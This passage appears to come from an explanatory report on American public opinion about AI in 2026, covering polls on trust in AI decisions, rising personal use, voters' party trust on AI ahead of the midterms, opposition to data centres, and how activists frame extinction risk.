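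But people who don't think a machine is much better than they are may be more willing to question it. A woman who thinks a welfare office's AI is no better than a clerk will appeal when it stops her payments. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that people were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. This reluctance to let AI decide alone protects people from a machine that often makes mistakes or serves someone else's interests, but they miss out on more as the machine improves.

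### What worried people do

Concern has not stopped people from using AI. Rutgers University found that 68 percent of Americans used it for personal purposes in 2026, up from 45 percent in late 2024. People can use AI and want its development slowed without being hypocrites, just as they can drive to work and want lower speed limits. Giving up ChatGPT would do almost nothing to slow that development. Some people also have little choice, since 31 percent of workers said their job required them to use AI. Growing use is therefore weak evidence that people are not worried.

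A few days before the midterm elections, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence who controlled Congress. But worried voters had no obvious party to vote for. In AP-NORC's poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on the issue. Voters who care about AI may also still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration.

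The data centres that run AI became an issue in several campaigns. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, while 21 percent supported them. Someone who votes against a data centre may be objecting to its noise or electricity use, so the vote is weak evidence of whether they think AI is smarter than they are.

Activists have found it hard to turn fear of extinction into lasting support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the warnings relate to them. They recommend talking about harms closer to people's everyday lives.

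*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reached a similar conclusion from focus groups held in July and August. One sequence of arguments appealed to both conservatives and liberals. It began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups show which messages people like, but not whether anyone will join a protest after hearing them. These groups also met before the September warnings, which may have made people more willing to hear about catastrophe first.
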